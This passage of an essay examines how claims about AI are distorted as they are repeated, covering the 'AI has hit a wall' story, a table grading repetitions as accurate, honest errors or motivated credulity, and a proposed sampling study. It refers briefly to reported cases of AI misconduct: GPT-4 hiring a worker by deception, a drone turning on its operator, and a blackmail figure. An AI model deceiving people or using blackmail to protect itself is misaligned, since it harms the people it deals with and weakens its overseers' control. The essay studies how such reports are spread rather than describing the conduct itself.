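In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, had levelled off. Both outlets also described other ways companies were trying to improve their models, such as giving them longer to reason.

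Many people shortened this to "AI progress has hit a wall", which turned a report about one method into a claim about the whole field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall, but he was raising money, so sceptics had good reason to discount his word. Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. GPT-4o, an earlier model, had scored about 5 per cent.

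One set of puzzles couldn't settle the matter, but it should have made people more careful about using the phrase. People started talking about a wall again in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed some of its users. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times mentioned in passing that people were using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

The shortened claim suited people who disliked AI companies, feared for their jobs or were tired of hearing about the end of the world. They had as much reason to accept it without checking as worried people had to accept the story about the drone.

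### Sorting the repeaters

To judge whether a repetition is accurate, it is enough to compare two texts. To judge why it is inaccurate, one needs evidence about the person who wrote it, and for these cases there is little:

| Repetition | Best description | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and SMARTmania on the 2024 survey | Accurate report | High |
| IFLScience calling the median a mean | Honest error | Fairly high, because the mistake weakened an alarming story |
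| Harari and colleagues on the 2022 survey | Honest error or motivated credulity | Low as to which |
| First reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker | Honest error, based on an incomplete source | Fairly high |
| The same story after Mitchell's article | Honest error or motivated credulity | Low |
| Hamilton's account of the drone | Honest error, by his own account | Low |
| First newspaper reports about the drone | Accurate report of a false story | Fairly high |
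| The blackmail figure without its setting | Motivated credulity, or bullshit if the sharer didn't care | Low |
| "AI has hit a wall" | Honest error or motivated credulity | Low |

Honest errors should sometimes make a claim less alarming and sometimes more. Harari and colleagues overstated the respondents' ties to the companies and used the higher of two medians. Both choices made their claim more alarming, which is some evidence of motivated credulity. But two choices are too few to establish a pattern, since if each were equally likely to make the claim more or less alarming, both would make it more alarming a quarter of the time.

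We can't tell from Hamilton's remark that nobody needed to run the experiment whether his story was bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, told without caring whether the experiment had happened. He made the remark afterwards, while defending himself, and could have said the same if he had misremembered where he heard the story.

None of these cases contains good evidence of lying, which would be something like a message, sent before publication, in which the person repeating the claim admits that it is false.

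### Why famous cases can't give a rate

The stories of the drone and the TaskRabbit worker became famous partly because they were striking and critics then found problems with them. People rarely write articles about a journalist copying a figure correctly. Counting errors among famous cases would therefore overstate how often claims are distorted as they are repeated.

Recent interviews with AI company staff raise a similar problem. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded 22 of them and had published 12 when SMARTmania described them. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

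To measure how often people distort claims when repeating them, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing what became of them. They could list every numerical claim in one year's safety reports and expert surveys, including the reassuring ones, then search news archives and social media for repetitions within six months. They would then draw a random sample and have two people, ideally with opposite views about AI, compare each repetition with its source. A sample of 400 repetitions would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. Testing whether people distort alarming claims more than reassuring ones would need a larger sample. If the true rates were 30 and 20 per cent, about 290 repetitions of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

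The researchers would also need to decide whether to count articles or readers. Suppose 90 accurate articles have 1,000 readers each and 10 inaccurate ones have 100,000 each. The inaccurate articles are 10 per cent of the total but account for about 92 per cent of the readings.

An error rate would still not show anyone's state of mind. To investigate that, the researchers could write to everyone in the sample who got a claim wrong, explain the mistake and record who corrected it. A credulous person may correct one claim and then accept the next just as easily, so the researchers would have to follow the same people through several claims, some alarming and some reassuring.
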